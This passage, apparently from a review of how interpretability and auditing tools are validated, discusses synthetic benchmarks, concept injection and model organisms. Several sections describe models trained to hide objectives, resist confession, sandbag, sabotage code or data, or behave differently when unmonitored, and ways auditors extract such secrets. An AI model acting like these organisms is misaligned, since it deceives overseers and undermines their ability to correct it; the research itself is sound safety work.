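Smith and colleagues suspect that the model had learned a habit of describing some nationalities more harshly, with no plan to deceive anyone. The monitor would be equally ineffective either way. Its accuracy on summaries written before training would be weak evidence of its accuracy on those written afterwards.

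Developers can reduce the risk by never using the metric as a training signal. But if they keep only the models that pass, they may still select for models that evade it. Suppose a detector catches 95% of models with a hidden goal, and a developer retrains each model that fails. If every new version still has the goal and an independent 5% chance of escaping detection, there is about a 40% chance that at least one of ten versions passes. If one passes, the developer would release a model with a hidden goal and a clean test result, even though nobody trained it to evade the detector. One safeguard is a second metric that the developer doesn't use to choose which model to release.

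### A test with no labelled population

Researchers have no reference cases for consciousness in language models, because they do not know any model to be conscious or unconscious. Van Rooyen's audit shows how much testing is still possible without them.

Van Rooyen started with a test based on global neuronal workspace theory, which holds that information becomes conscious in an all-or-none event that makes it available across the brain. If so, brain responses to a barely audible sound should fall into two groups, depending on whether the sound got through, rather than vary smoothly. In the version for language models, a text gives a varying number of clues about an unnamed concept, and a decoder, similar to a probe, converts the activations at one layer into a single number. He uses "consciousness" here only to mean that information is available for report and use, not to mean felt experience.

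People's responses to the same sound vary from trial to trial, but a model's activations for the same text do not, so the variation has to come from using different concepts. Some concepts are easier to recognise than others. Suppose half become recognisable after about two clues and the rest after about six, with the response rising smoothly for each. At four clues, the responses will form a high group and a low group, even though no concept produces a sudden jump. The human test's smooth model assumes the same threshold for every item, so a two-group model fits these data better and the test wrongly indicates a sudden jump.

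Van Rooyen measured how often this happens by simulating 12,000 sets of smoothly varying responses under 12 settings. When it used the human test's models unchanged, the test wrongly found two groups in 989 sets, including 651 of the 1,000 at the setting where thresholds varied most. He then adapted the test to language models and scored each statistical model by how well it predicted responses it had not been fitted to. The adapted test made no such errors in the 12,000 sets and found two groups in 599 of 600 sets that had them.

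These results have the limits already described for other reference populations. The 600 sets were all clear cases that were easy to detect. Zero errors in the 1,000 sets at any one setting still allows an error rate of 0.3%. The test's uncertainty intervals were also too narrow at 6 of the 12 settings. Van Rooyen concludes that the test is not yet ready to confirm anything about a real model.

The simulated data act as a reference population for testing whether a set of responses forms two groups or varies smoothly. The answer is known because a program generated the data. More simulations could make the test better at finding two groups, but they would not show whether two groups of responses in a language model indicate conscious access. Van Rooyen leaves that question to other evidence and cites Koch's argument that an indicator's success in brains gives no independent reason to trust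 it in machines.

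## Networks and activations whose content was set by the experimenter

Van Rooyen's simulated data came with known answers. Researchers can get similar certainty from an engineered device, a network built to carry out a chosen program, or activations they have edited themselves, because they don't have to infer the label from the system's behaviour or training.

### A microprocessor studied as if it were a brain

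*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) applied standard neuroscience methods to a chip from early home computers and games consoles. Enthusiasts had worked out the connections among its 3,510 transistors from microscope images and written a simulation accurate enough to run video games. Jonas and Kording recorded every transistor while the simulated chip started up Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

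They also disabled transistors one at a time, much as neuroscientists study the effects of brain damage. Disabling 1,565 of them had no effect, and disabling another 1,560 stopped all three games. The remaining 385 affected only one or two games. These transistors do simple jobs such as adding binary digits, but a researcher who didn't know the design might conclude that the chip has "Donkey Kong transistors".

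Other methods also gave a mixture of true and misleading results:

| Method | Result | What the chip's design shows |
|---|---|---|
| Tuning curves, which relate one unit's activity to a stimulus | A few transistors responded strongly to the brightness of the last pixel drawn | The five examples shown had no direct role in setting brightness |
| Granger causality, which tests whether one region's past activity helps predict another's | The registers influence the accumulator, but in Pitfall the accumulator does not influence the registers | The first finding is right and the second is wrong |
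| Dimensionality reduction, which summarises all the transistors in a few signals | Some signals matched the chip's clock and its switching between reading and writing memory | Both signals are real, but they don't explain how the chip carries out instructions |

Jonas and Kording concluded that the methods found real structure but fell well short of a satisfying understanding. This was a judgement, because they had no numerical score for understanding. They acknowledged that the lesion experiment might have been more informative if they could have made the chip repeat a single operation. Most of the differences they list between a brain and a chip, such as the brain's random behaviour and many types of cell, should make a brain harder to analyse.

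### Networks built around a known circuit

Tracr made it possible to run this kind of test on transformers. It compiles programs written in a language called RASP into transformers. Of RASP's two main kinds of operation, one changes the value at each position separately, and Tracr turns it into a feed-forward layer, which processes each token on its own. The other averages values from selected positions and becomes an attention layer, which moves information between tokens.

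The program that tracks the fraction of letters that were "x" needs only an MLP layer followed by an attention layer. Lindner and colleagues got a network with four layers because their architecture always starts with attention and alternates between the two kinds, so the first and last layers do nothing.

Gupta and colleagues used activation swaps to train the more natural-looking networks in InterpBench to implement known circuits. They ran a network on two inputs and copied one component's activations from the second run into the first. They made the same swap in the known program and penalised the network if its output differed from the program's. This method alone left components outside the circuit free to affect the output, so they also penalised any change in output when those components were swapped.

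Even when researchers set the circuits themselves, how well they know them depends on how they test them. When Gupta and colleagues replaced the activations of components outside the circuits with average values, the output didn't change, but replacing some of them with zeros did change it. They say this may mean the circuits are not entirely accurate, although many researchers consider zeroing unreliable.

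### Scoring a circuit-finding method

A circuit-finding method typically scores each connection between components, and its users keep those that score above a cut-off. The compiled "x" network has an input, four layers and an output. Each part can read from every earlier part, so 15 connections are possible. The network uses only four: the marking layer reads the letters from the input, the averaging layer reads the marks from the marking layer and the letters' positions from the input, and the output reads the average.

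Suppose that a method's six highest scores are as follows, and that the other nine connections score below 0.20:

| From | To | Score | In the true circuit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging layer | Output | 0.95 | Yes |
| Marking layer | Averaging layer | 0.90 | Yes |
| Input | Marking layer | 0.80 | Yes |
| Marking layer | Output | 0.40 | No |
| Averaging layer | Empty last layer | 0.30 | No |
| Input | Averaging layer | 0.20 | Yes |

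With a cut-off of 0.25, the method finds 3 of the 4 true connections, a sensitivity of 0.75. It wrongly keeps 2 of the 11 false connections, so its specificity is 0.82. True connections outscore false ones in 42 of the 44 possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.95.

When researchers don't know the true circuit, they often check whether the connections a method keeps can reproduce the network's output. A method that kept all 15 connections would pass this check perfectly, but its specificity would be 0.

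Gupta and colleagues compared five methods on 16 of their networks. ACDC, which tests connections by intervening on them, clearly beat subnetwork probing, which learns which components it can switch off (p ≈ 0.0004). Earlier comparisons, which relied mostly on circuits worked out by hand, had found little difference between the two.

How the researchers built the networks may have affected this result. Subnetwork probing relies on gradients, which measure how the output responds to tiny changes inside the network. Gradients were very small in these networks, possibly because the researchers had trained them until they matched their circuits perfectly. The method's reliance on gradients may therefore matter less in ordinary networks. One gradient-based method did about as well as ACDC, so small gradients did not hurt every method that uses them.

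In *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, Thurnherr and Riesen (2024) trained a model to recover the original program from a compiled network's weights. It reproduced more than 30% of the test programs exactly, and more than 70% of its programs behaved the same as the originals. They attribute this partly to the simple form of compiled weights, so the result is weak evidence about networks that learned from data.

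These networks are also too small to test some newer tools. Much recent interpretability research uses sparse autoencoders, which are meant to separate thousands of concepts, but each InterpBench network performs one task and represents only a few concepts.

### Synthetic activations for sparse autoencoders

Many researchers think that a language model represents each concept as a direction, a particular pattern across its activations. Directions can overlap slightly, which leaves room for many more concepts than there are activations per token. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns a long list of directions, called latents, and rewrites each token's activations as a sum of a few of them. Ideally, each latent matches one concept the model uses, but nobody knows the true list of concepts for a real model.

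In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) generate artificial activations of 768 numbers each from 16,384 known directions, or features. Some features form hierarchies, in which one feature can be active only when another is, as "golden retriever" would require "dog". They trained autoencoders with 4,096 latents and tested each latent as a detector of its best-matching feature. They measured performance with the F1 score, which combines sensitivity with the share of detections that are correct and equals 1 for a perfect detector. The best type of autoencoder scored about 0.88, while simple probes trained on labelled examples averaged 0.974.

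Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe the benchmark as a best case because autoencoders may do worse on real models, where some concepts may not be single directions. They also point out that nobody knows how many features a real model has or how much those features overlap.

How the experimenter constructs the activations can greatly affect the results. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) packed 3,200 features into 100 numbers and made some features much more common than others. Their autoencoders reproduced 71% of the variance in the activations, which researchers would usually consider fairly good. But three of the four types recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, almost all of them common ones, so good reconstruction is weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the right features. The fourth type, TopK, recovered 43% of the features,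 and 99.9% when every feature was equally common.

Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, used synthetic activations to check three other measures of autoencoder quality:

- **Sparse probing** measures how well a probe can recognise a concept from only a few latents.
- **Targeted probe perturbation** deletes the latents that matter most to a probe for one category, such as a profession, and checks whether probes for similar categories still work.
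- **Spurious correlation removal** trains a probe on biased data, in which every doctor might be a man, then deletes the latents linked to gender and measures how much of the bias disappears.

Chanin trained 35 autoencoders and calculated the rank correlation between their scores on each measure and how closely their latents matched the true features. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings are in the same order, 0 means they have no relationship, and −1 means they are in reverse order.

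| Measure (number of latents used or deleted) | Lowest setting | Middle setting | Highest setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing (1, 4, 16) | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.82 |
| Targeted probe perturbation (10, 100, 500) | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| Spurious correlation removal (10, 100, 500) | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |

The sparse probing figures are for concepts that combine a feature the autoencoders had room for with one they did not.

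Chanin built a perfect autoencoder from the true features. Spurious correlation removal, at its standard setting of 10 latents, scored it below 11 of the 35 trained autoencoders, though the measure otherwise looks acceptable at that setting. Targeted probe perturbation has no correlation with quality at its standard setting, also 10 latents. It had a correlation of 0.42 on features that the autoencoders had no room to represent, where a valid measure should show none. On a real model, Google's Gemma 2, scores on both measures with 500 latents deleted fell during training, as if training had made the autoencoders worse.

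Sparse probing was the most reliable of the three, but it distinguished poorly between good autoencoders and better ones. On single features, accuracy with 16 latents was above 0.99 for almost every trained autoencoder, although their match with the true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

### Random networks as negative controls

Automated interpretability, another popular measure, requires real text, so Chanin could not test it on synthetic activations. A language model reads passages in which a latent is active and describes what they have in common. A model then uses the description to predict where else the latent will be active, and the latent scores well if the predictions are right.

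Researchers can still test this measure with a negative control, a case known to lack the property it measures. A transformer with random weights has learned nothing, so a measure of learned concepts should give it a low score. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. They replaced the weights with random numbers of the same average size and spread, trained sparse autoencoders on the resulting activations, and scored 100 latents from each autoencoder.

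In the largest model, the ROC curves for the trained and random networks overlapped. The measure did detect complete noise, since a trained model scored close to chance when the researchers gave it a fresh random input vector each time a word appeared.

Patterns in ordinary text explain at least part of the result. Even in a random network, the same word always enters as the same list of numbers, so a latent can learn to respond to that word. One latent in an untrained network responded to "papers" and another to "trainers". A description of such a latent can be quite accurate, but it describes a pattern in the text rather than something the network has learned. The measure may therefore be a valid test of how easily someone can describe a latent, but not of whether the latent reflects learning.

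Heap and colleagues counted how many different words activated each latent. In trained models, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of words, while those in random networks mostly responded to one or a few. The interpretability scores separated trained from random networks better in the smallest models, so the measure does not fail equally at every model size.

Korznikov and colleagues randomised part of the autoencoder instead of the language model. They gave fixed random values to either the latents' directions or the patterns that activate them, then trained the rest. In another version, the directions could move, but not far from their random starting points.

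| Measure | Partly random autoencoders | Fully trained autoencoders |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance reproduced | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Sparse probing | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Causal editing (changing one fact without changing others) | 0.73 | 0.72 |

"Partly random" covers a wide range. In the version with limited movement, each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point, where 1 means identical and 0 means at right angles. A direction can meet this limit and still reach a similarity of 0.6 with a feature at right angles to its starting point. That version could therefore learn quite a lot, which makes its good scores less surprising.

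A score of 0.90 for interpretability is poor evidence of learned features when a partly random autoencoder scores 0.87, though these controls do not show that trained autoencoders find nothing real. Users should therefore look at how far a score exceeds that of a suitable random control, and repeat the measurements when the gap is small. When Chanin reran sparse probing on one autoencoder with different random seeds, the results implied that scores from two single runs had to differ by 0.012 to 0.035, depending on the setting, before the difference was reliable.

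Probes need a similar control with random labels. A linear probe with 4,000 inputs can almost always fit 1,000 training texts perfectly, even if a coin toss decided each label, so high accuracy on the training texts is not evidence that the activations encode the label. On new texts with their own random labels, accuracy should be about 50%. A clearly higher figure suggests a mistake, such as the same texts appearing in both sets.

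### Concepts injected into a model's activations

Researchers can also set part of a large language model's internal state while it runs. They find a vector that represents a concept, add it to the activations, and ask the model what it detects. Since they know which vector they added and when, they can count correct detections and false alarms.

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) describes the main experiments, which Anthropic ran on its Claude models. Lindsey recorded a model's activations as it prepared to answer a request such as "Tell me about dust", then subtracted its average activations for other words. He told the model that researchers might inject a thought and asked whether it detected one. An answer succeeded only if the model reported an injection before mentioning the word and then identified the concept correctly.

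Claude Opus 4.1, a 2025 model and one of the two best in the study, succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. It raised no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection, which is compatible with a true rate of up to 3%, so its balanced accuracy was about 0.6. A report of an injected thought would be fairly good evidence that there was one, but a denial would be only weak evidence that there was none. In one trial with the "ocean" vector, for example, the model denied detecting anything and added that "the ocean remains calm and undisturbed".

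Lindsey tested whether injections simply make the model more likely to say yes by injecting the same vectors while asking unrelated questions whose correct answer was no. Yes answers did not increase. Random vectors led the model to report an injection in 9 of 100 trials, though only when they were much stronger than the concept vectors. The words it named showed no clear pattern, so it may have detected a disturbance and made up the content.

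The false alarm rate was essentially zero in Anthropic's public models but high in some versions trained to avoid refusing requests. Models without any chat training also had many false alarms, and none detected injections at a higher rate than it raised false alarms. Researchers would therefore need to measure the false alarm rate separately for each model.

The wording of the question mattered too. When Lindsey asked only whether Opus 4.1 was experiencing anything unusual, injection raised the share of yes answers from 20% to 42%. But only 2 of the 50 answers suggested that the model had detected the injected concept.

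Later tests used openly available models. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), researchers injected 500 concepts into Gemma 3 27B, and the model reported an injection at least 32% of the time for 242 of them. The concept vectors explained 44% of the variation in detection rates, so a model's average detection rate depends heavily on which concepts the researchers choose.

The rates also depend on which answers researchers count. Strong injections often produce garbled text, and *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) excludes those answers. Suppose 40 of 100 injections produce nonsense and the model reports an injection in 30 of the other 60. The detection rate is 50% if researchers count only coherent answers and 30% if they count every injection.

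Grading errors matter most when false alarms are rare. *Steering Awareness* (2025) describes an automatic grader that looked for key phrases. It agreed with human graders on 97% of the answers it classed as detections, but mistook phrases such as "I detect nothing" for detections. If a model often denied an injection in those words, the grader could count its denials as false alarms.

Experimenters can know which vector they added without knowing exactly what the model then represents. A weak injection may have little effect on later layers, in which case failing to detect it is hardly a mistake. *Latent Introspection* (2026) first checked that its vectors had the intended effect, for example that the "cat" vector made the model talk about cats. It also switched the injection off before the model answered, so the vector could not directly push the answer towards the concept.

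Researchers could use injections to test a probe as well, but for a linear probe the test may be too easy. If w is the list of the probe's weights, x the original activations, v the injected vector and α its strength, the weighted sum behind the probe's score becomes

w · (x + αv) = w · x + α(w · v).

If the probe's weights point in roughly the same direction as the injected vector, the probe's score rises in proportion to the injection's strength. A strong enough injection will therefore push the score above any cut-off, whether or not the probe could detect the concept when it occurs without injection.

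Lindsey acknowledges that injection puts models in an unnatural setting. In another experiment, he changed the internal state through instructions instead, asking models to copy out a sentence while thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums". He then measured how closely their activations matched the vector for that word. The match was stronger when he told them to think about the word than when he told them not to, but it was above the baseline in both cases. The resulting state is closer to one that a model produces by itself, but its label is less certain because it assumes that the model followed the instruction.

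## Testing audit tools on models with implanted behaviours

An injected concept affects a model only while the experimenter keeps adding it. Auditors usually look for something more lasting, such as a bias or goal that influences a model's answers across many conversations. Researchers create known cases by training a behaviour into a model's weights, then test whether an auditor who doesn't know what it is can find it.

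Security researchers built similar populations earlier, from image and text classifiers with backdoors. A backdoored network works normally unless its input contains a trigger, such as a small patch in the corner of a picture, that makes it give an answer the attacker has chosen. *LoRA as Oracle* (2026), a paper on detecting and removing backdoors, includes a test on 48 networks without backdoors. The detector wrongly flagged 12 of them, a false positive rate of 25%. A test on backdoored networks alone would not have revealed this problem, yet some of the best-known tests on language models have included no clean models.

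### Implanting a behaviour and training against confession

All 56 models in AuditBench play a fictional assistant called PRISM-4. Sheshadri and colleagues implanted each behaviour in two ways. In one, they instructed a version of Claude to act out the behaviour in conversations with another model, then trained Llama to give the same replies without the instruction. Half of the training set was these transcripts, and the other half was ordinary conversations, included to keep Llama's behaviour normal elsewhere.

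To create the synthetic documents, a language model first invented a world, with about ten key facts, in which researchers discover the behaviour in PRISM-4. Another model then wrote documents set in that world. During this training, Llama only learns to predict text about PRISM-4 and never practises the behaviour itself. When a prompt later tells Llama that it is PRISM-4, it acts as the documents describe.

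To train the AuditBench models not to confess, the researchers first built an automated interrogator to elicit confessions, sometimes by prefilling (writing the first words of the model's reply for it). Another language model rewrote each confession as an innocent answer. The researchers then trained half the models on the rewritten answers alone, and trained the other half on the same answers while also penalising the original confessions.

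In the first release of AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues reported that stricter training reduced how often models confessed to their implanted behaviours. The rate fell from about 51% of test prompts to about 2% for models trained on documents, and from about 9% to about 1% for models trained on transcripts.

The researchers later found a mistake in the stricter training. On average, about 11% of its examples had a user's message where the model's reply should have been, so some models had learned to finish an answer and then write the user's next message. The researchers discovered this by scanning 11,060 audit transcripts for behaviour they had not meant to implant. They corrected the data, retrained the affected models and repeated the experiments. Training can implant behaviours that a model organism's makers did not intend, so its label may be incomplete.

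Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, recommend checking for such side effects. They argue that a model organism should also stay about as capable as the original model and produce text and activations that look natural. They reviewed 11 earlier projects, including AuditBench, and found that all had measured how often the implanted behaviour appeared but none had fully measured general chat ability. Sheshadri and colleagues did test how well three of their retrained models followed instructions, and these kept 95% of Llama's performance on average.

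Researchers who reuse a model organism may also want to recheck its main label. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) tested AuditBench models built on a smaller base model, Qwen3-14B. AuditBench's tests had already found the behaviours in these models, but the team set its own criteria in advance for how clearly a model had to show its behaviour compared with unmodified Qwen, and used them to select seven models.

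### The 2025 auditing game

Anthropic tested human auditors on one model with a hidden objective. Its researchers taught a version of Claude about 52 fictional biases in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. One supposed bias was towards recipes containing chocolate, even when it did not suit the dish. The model learned to aim for high scores by catering to such biases, and the researchers then trained it to hide this objective.

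VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive* describes a game in which four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective. The three teams that had its weights and a sample of its training data found the objective. The fourth could only send the model messages through an API and failed despite extensive efforts.

One successful technique made the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply. The model had learned to keep the secret when speaking as the assistant, but not as the user. Samuel Marks, a researcher, told VentureBeat that the simulated user sometimes revealed the secret outright. Researchers also used sparse autoencoders to find latents that were active when the model seemed to be considering its objective, even during innocuous conversations.

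The three successful teams had to name the objective, which would be very hard to do by luck. It is less certain why the fourth team, which had only API access, failed. If one team was going to fail for reasons unrelated to access, there was a one in four chance that it would be this one. The result also can't separate the value of the weights from that of the training data, because the successful teams had both.

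Marks hopes that developers will eventually give new models to skilled auditors and take some assurance if the auditors find no hidden goal. The strength of that assurance depends on how often the same auditors find hidden goals that do exist. Testing auditors on one model can't establish that rate, and human auditors can't repeat the test on the same model once they know the answer.

AI agents can repeat the same auditing game because each run starts with no memory of the last. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an agent with chat, interpretability and data-search tools solved the game in 13% of attempts. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the rate to 42%. The interpretability and data-search tools were essential to winning. These rates may be somewhat inflated because the researchers had also used the game to develop the agent.

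*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) recreates the original model with Llama 3.3 70B, because outside researchers could not study the original. The researchers used the original synthetic documents but replaced reinforcement learning with a simpler method, which trains the model to prefer high-scoring answers over low-scoring ones. The model also exploited biases that they had left out of this second stage of training, which suggests it had learned something more general than a list of habits.

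After being trained not to confess, the replica almost never revealed its objective. Making it write the user's message and asking it to complete a third-person description of the assistant both stopped working. The second method had revealed information about the biases in 11.4% of attempts on the original model.

A sparse autoencoder made for ordinary Llama contained a promising latent, which activated when the model cited a country's population unnecessarily, recommended a film or exploited several other biases. But the latent also activates on chemistry and other technical text, and the researchers knew about the biases when they interpreted it. They did not run a new auditing game, so nobody knows whether a blind team would have recognised the latent's significance.

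### What helped the AuditBench agent

Sheshadri and colleagues designed AuditBench to compare audit tools across many models. Their investigator agent, which runs on Claude Haiku 4.5, can always chat with the target model and set its instructions. In most conditions it also has one other tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, the agent must make ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A separate language model counts the audit as a success if any of the ten matches the behaviour's label. The researchers ran the agent 16 times on each model with each tool, giving 896 audits per tool.

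| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, scaffolded | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's message, scaffolded | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, scaffolded | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without scaffolding | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated testing program | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

In text completion, the model continues raw text that is not formatted as a chat. "Scaffolded" means that another language model writes 20 or 100 varied inputs, runs them all and gives the agent the results. Without scaffolding, the agent could use the same techniques but did no better than with chat alone.

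The three best tools are all black-box, but they require more control than an ordinary chat window gives, since people using one usually can't write the start of the model's reply or make the model write the user's turn.

The white-box tools included sparse autoencoders and steering, which adds a vector to the activations. They also included the logit lens, which translates activations from a middle layer into the words the model seems likely to produce, and the activation oracle, a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words. On average, white-box tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had been trained on documents and then given the milder training against confession. On the other models, they had little effect or slightly lowered the success rate. This was one of several ways the results depended on how the researchers had implanted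 and concealed the behaviour.

Sparse autoencoders helped most clearly with a model that was sceptical of AI regulation. Using chat alone, the auditing agent identified this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs. It succeeded in 8 when it could also see latents related to AI governance and criticism of government, and in 15 with either scaffolded text completion or prefilling.

That model was also one of 12 that the researchers had used to tune the tools. The overall results include behaviours from this development set as well as new ones, so they may overstate how well the tools work on new behaviours. A diagnostic cut-off can look too accurate for the same reason when it is scored on the patients used to choose it. This overlap does not explain why black-box tools beat white-box ones, because the researchers used the same set to develop both.

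### Useful evidence that the agent did not use

The researchers also tested the tools without the agent by giving each tool's output directly to a language model, which either tried to name the behaviour or judged whether the output contained strong evidence of it. Some tools that did well on these tests helped the agent little. Sheshadri and colleagues call this difference the tool-to-agent gap.

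In two-thirds of the runs that offered text completion, the agent never tried it. When it could prefill a reply, it often chose words that the model would probably have said anyway.

Other tools distracted the agent. Models steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they did not have, and the agent then investigated these false confessions. The agent identified one model's excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 runs with Petri's transcripts, up from 17 with chat alone. But it identified another model's strong concern for animal welfare in only 37 runs with the transcripts, down from 60 with chat alone. Agents that read Petri's summaries asked the target model about a third as many questions as agents with chat alone, and half of the agents with summaries used their questions to pursue ideas from them.

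The agent could also draw the wrong conclusion from good evidence. Petri's summaries of one model described enthusiasm that grew during a conversation, which was the implanted behaviour, but the agent took it for flattery. A judge who already knows the label can recognise such evidence much more easily than an investigator who has to think of the right hypothesis.

A tool's success rate therefore depends partly on who is using it. A more capable investigator than Haiku 4.5 might use the same tools better, which could change the ranking. The software that calculates PCI works the same way whoever runs it, although people still have to record a usable signal.

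AuditBench's scoring also has no penalty for wrong guesses. An agent that listed the same ten common faults for every model, including flattery, would probably get credit on the models that flatter. Running the agent on unmodified Llama and comparing its guesses with each of the 14 labels would show how much credit it gets by chance. The missing penalty matters less for comparing tools, because every tool benefits from the same rule, but it makes 58% hard to interpret as a detection rate.

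### Models that keep a secret

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, tested black-box and white-box tools on the narrower task of uncovering information that a model uses but refuses to reveal. One type of model gave hints about a secret word, another followed a coded instruction, and the third gave advice suited to a man or a woman while denying knowing the user's gender. In tests, the models used their secrets about as well as the original models did when told the information openly.

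The auditor was a smaller language model. Its prompt described the kind of secret to look for and included a conversation, sometimes with a tool's output. When the conversation contained direct questions about the secret, the best black-box methods were prefilling and having the audited model write the user's message. With these methods, the auditor identified the coded instruction and the user's gender correctly more than 90% of the time. White-box tools also helped with these two secrets, but less. Almost nothing worked well for the secret word, because training had strongly suppressed that word.

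Cywiński and colleagues suggest that the white-box tools had weaker results because a model can refuse a direct question without using the secret, so its activations may contain no trace of it. The tools did better on questions that required the model to use the secret, such as requests for advice that depends on gender.

As a control, the researchers applied the same white-box tools to the original models, which had no secrets. The output generally did not help the auditor, so the successful readings had come from the implanted secret and not from the wording of the prompts. The exception was the coded instruction, which the original model could already partly decode.

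In an earlier draft of the study, white-box tools got better results for the secret word, but this was an artifact of how the models had been trained. The researchers had used only a few hundred examples, all about the secret, which left traces of it in activations where it would not normally appear. The advantage disappeared when they mixed in ten times as much unrelated chat.

In all these experiments, the auditor knew there was a secret to find. The experiments therefore measure how well a tool reveals a secret's content, but provide little evidence about how often an auditor would wrongly suspect a model of having one.

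### Audits that included clean models

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested directly whether auditors would wrongly suspect benign models. One team trained two models to underperform deliberately on certain tests and prepared three benign models. Another team, which did not know which was which, had to find the two sandbagging models.

The labels were unusually reliable. Each sandbagging model had a password that raised its performance by at least 10 percentage points on at least one test, so the first team could prove it was capable of doing better. The benign models had to perform within 5 points of the models they came from. Some also had harmless oddities, such as overusing double negatives or switching languages. Like the ketamine volunteers in PCI's calibration, these models could reveal whether a test was responding to the wrong property.

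The auditors had 160 person-hours for the first phase, in which they could read transcripts, try prompts and use probes. They classified one of the five models correctly. They flagged all three benign models and missed a sandbagger, writing that it was "the only model that should be deployed". One of the benign models was a small version of Llama padded with layers that did nothing. The auditors had the unpadded version as a trusted reference, yet they estimated a 95% chance that the padded model was sandbagging.

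In the second phase, the auditors could also train the models. Training on a single correct answer to a test question restored one sandbagger's performance, which exposed it. The auditors also cleared one benign model, but they missed the sandbagger they had previously caught.

| Phase | Sandbaggers flagged | Benign models flagged | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without training | 1 of 2 | 3 of 3 | 0.25 |
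| With training | 1 of 2 | 2 of 3 | 0.42 |

Both results are below the 0.5 expected from guessing, though five models are far too few to estimate an error rate. Taylor and colleagues say the same of all ten models they used, including five from an easier practice game. Later analysis showed that training on one correct answer could restore both sandbaggers' performance, but it sometimes improved benign models too, so it is better for removing sandbagging than for detecting it.

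Anthropic had more success with models that made little effort to hide. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested a lighter version of the audit that Anthropic runs before releasing a model. They trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data or breaking code, and included two benign versions. They did not train the saboteurs to evade an audit.

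Petri ran about 2,100 test conversations from about 700 different instructions, scored each one for signs of misconduct, and produced an overall report. Sam Bowman, who has a similar role in the company's real audits, then had two hours to classify the five models without knowing their labels. He classified all five correctly, putting the probability of being a saboteur above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each benign model.

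The automated part alone exposed only the most blatant saboteur. The other two had average scores no higher than the benign models', and the overall reports did not identify them. But Petri's scores and summaries for individual conversations almost always flagged the sabotage, and Bowman found the sabotage by reading some of the highest-scoring conversations.

An average can hide such evidence. Suppose 20 of 2,100 conversations contain obvious sabotage and score 10, while the rest average 2. The average rises only from 2 to 2.08, a difference that ordinary variation between models could easily hide. Looking at the highest scores avoids this problem, much as PCI researchers keep the highest value from several stimulation sites. It also makes a model without the behaviour more likely to be flagged by mistake, which is one reason to have a person read the conversations.

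Treutlein and colleagues note that both benign versions misbehaved more than the public version of Sonnet 4.5. If they had used the public version as the control, the scores alone would have identified every saboteur. Using the benign versions made the test harder and more informative, because the auditor had to distinguish sabotage from general bad behaviour.

Even so, five correct answers leave a lot of uncertainty. The audit missed none of the three saboteurs, but by the formula used earlier for PCI, the true miss rate for similar models could still be as high as 63%. It raised no false alarms on the two benign models, but the false positive rate could be as high as 78%. The audit can catch open sabotage, but its success here is weak evidence that it would catch models that hide their intentions or make errors that look like honest mistakes.

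Researchers can learn more from a small set of models by giving each one a matched control. Kane and colleagues trained five models to misbehave only when told that nobody would review their answers, for example by leaving out safety warnings. For each model, they trained a control that behaved well whether or not it was told this. Ten black-box attacks produced the hidden behaviour about equally often in both models of a pair, so the researchers could not use the attacks to tell the two models apart.

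The researchers then trained every model on open examples of the relevant misbehaviour, letting only a small fraction of its weights change. When that fraction was 5%, the model that already had the behaviour learned to show it more strongly than its control in all five pairs. A useless method would produce this result by chance about 3% of the time.

This result is promising, but an auditor would have to suspect a particular behaviour to prepare the examples. The fraction of weights that worked best also differed between behaviours, and Kane and colleagues did not compare the method with others in a realistic audit. Anthropic's evaluation-building agent has a similar limitation, because somebody must first describe the behaviour. Given a description, the agent built a test that distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it in 88% of runs.

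### How these populations compare with PCI's

Model organisms have some of the strengths of PCI's reference population. Researchers set the labels without using the tool under test, and auditors can work without seeing those labels. AuditBench applies the same scoring procedure to every run, and the sandbagging game set its rules for a correct verdict in advance. Researchers can also share copies of the models with other teams, who can then test a new tool on the same cases as an old one.

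However, these labels are less informative than those for PCI, because they describe a model organism's training and outputs, whereas a volunteer's report after waking describes the experience itself. The labels don't establish whether the model believes what it denies, which matters most for lie detectors.

Clean cases are the larger gap. PCI's calibration included people who were asleep or anaesthetised, and many of the healthy volunteers provided readings in both conscious and unconscious states. Most tests on models with implanted behaviours have few clean models or none:

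| Test | Models with the behaviour | Clean models to audit | Clean models flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 auditing game | 1 | 0 | Not measured |
| AuditBench | 56 | 0 | Not measured |
| Secret-keeping models | 6 | 0 | Not measured |
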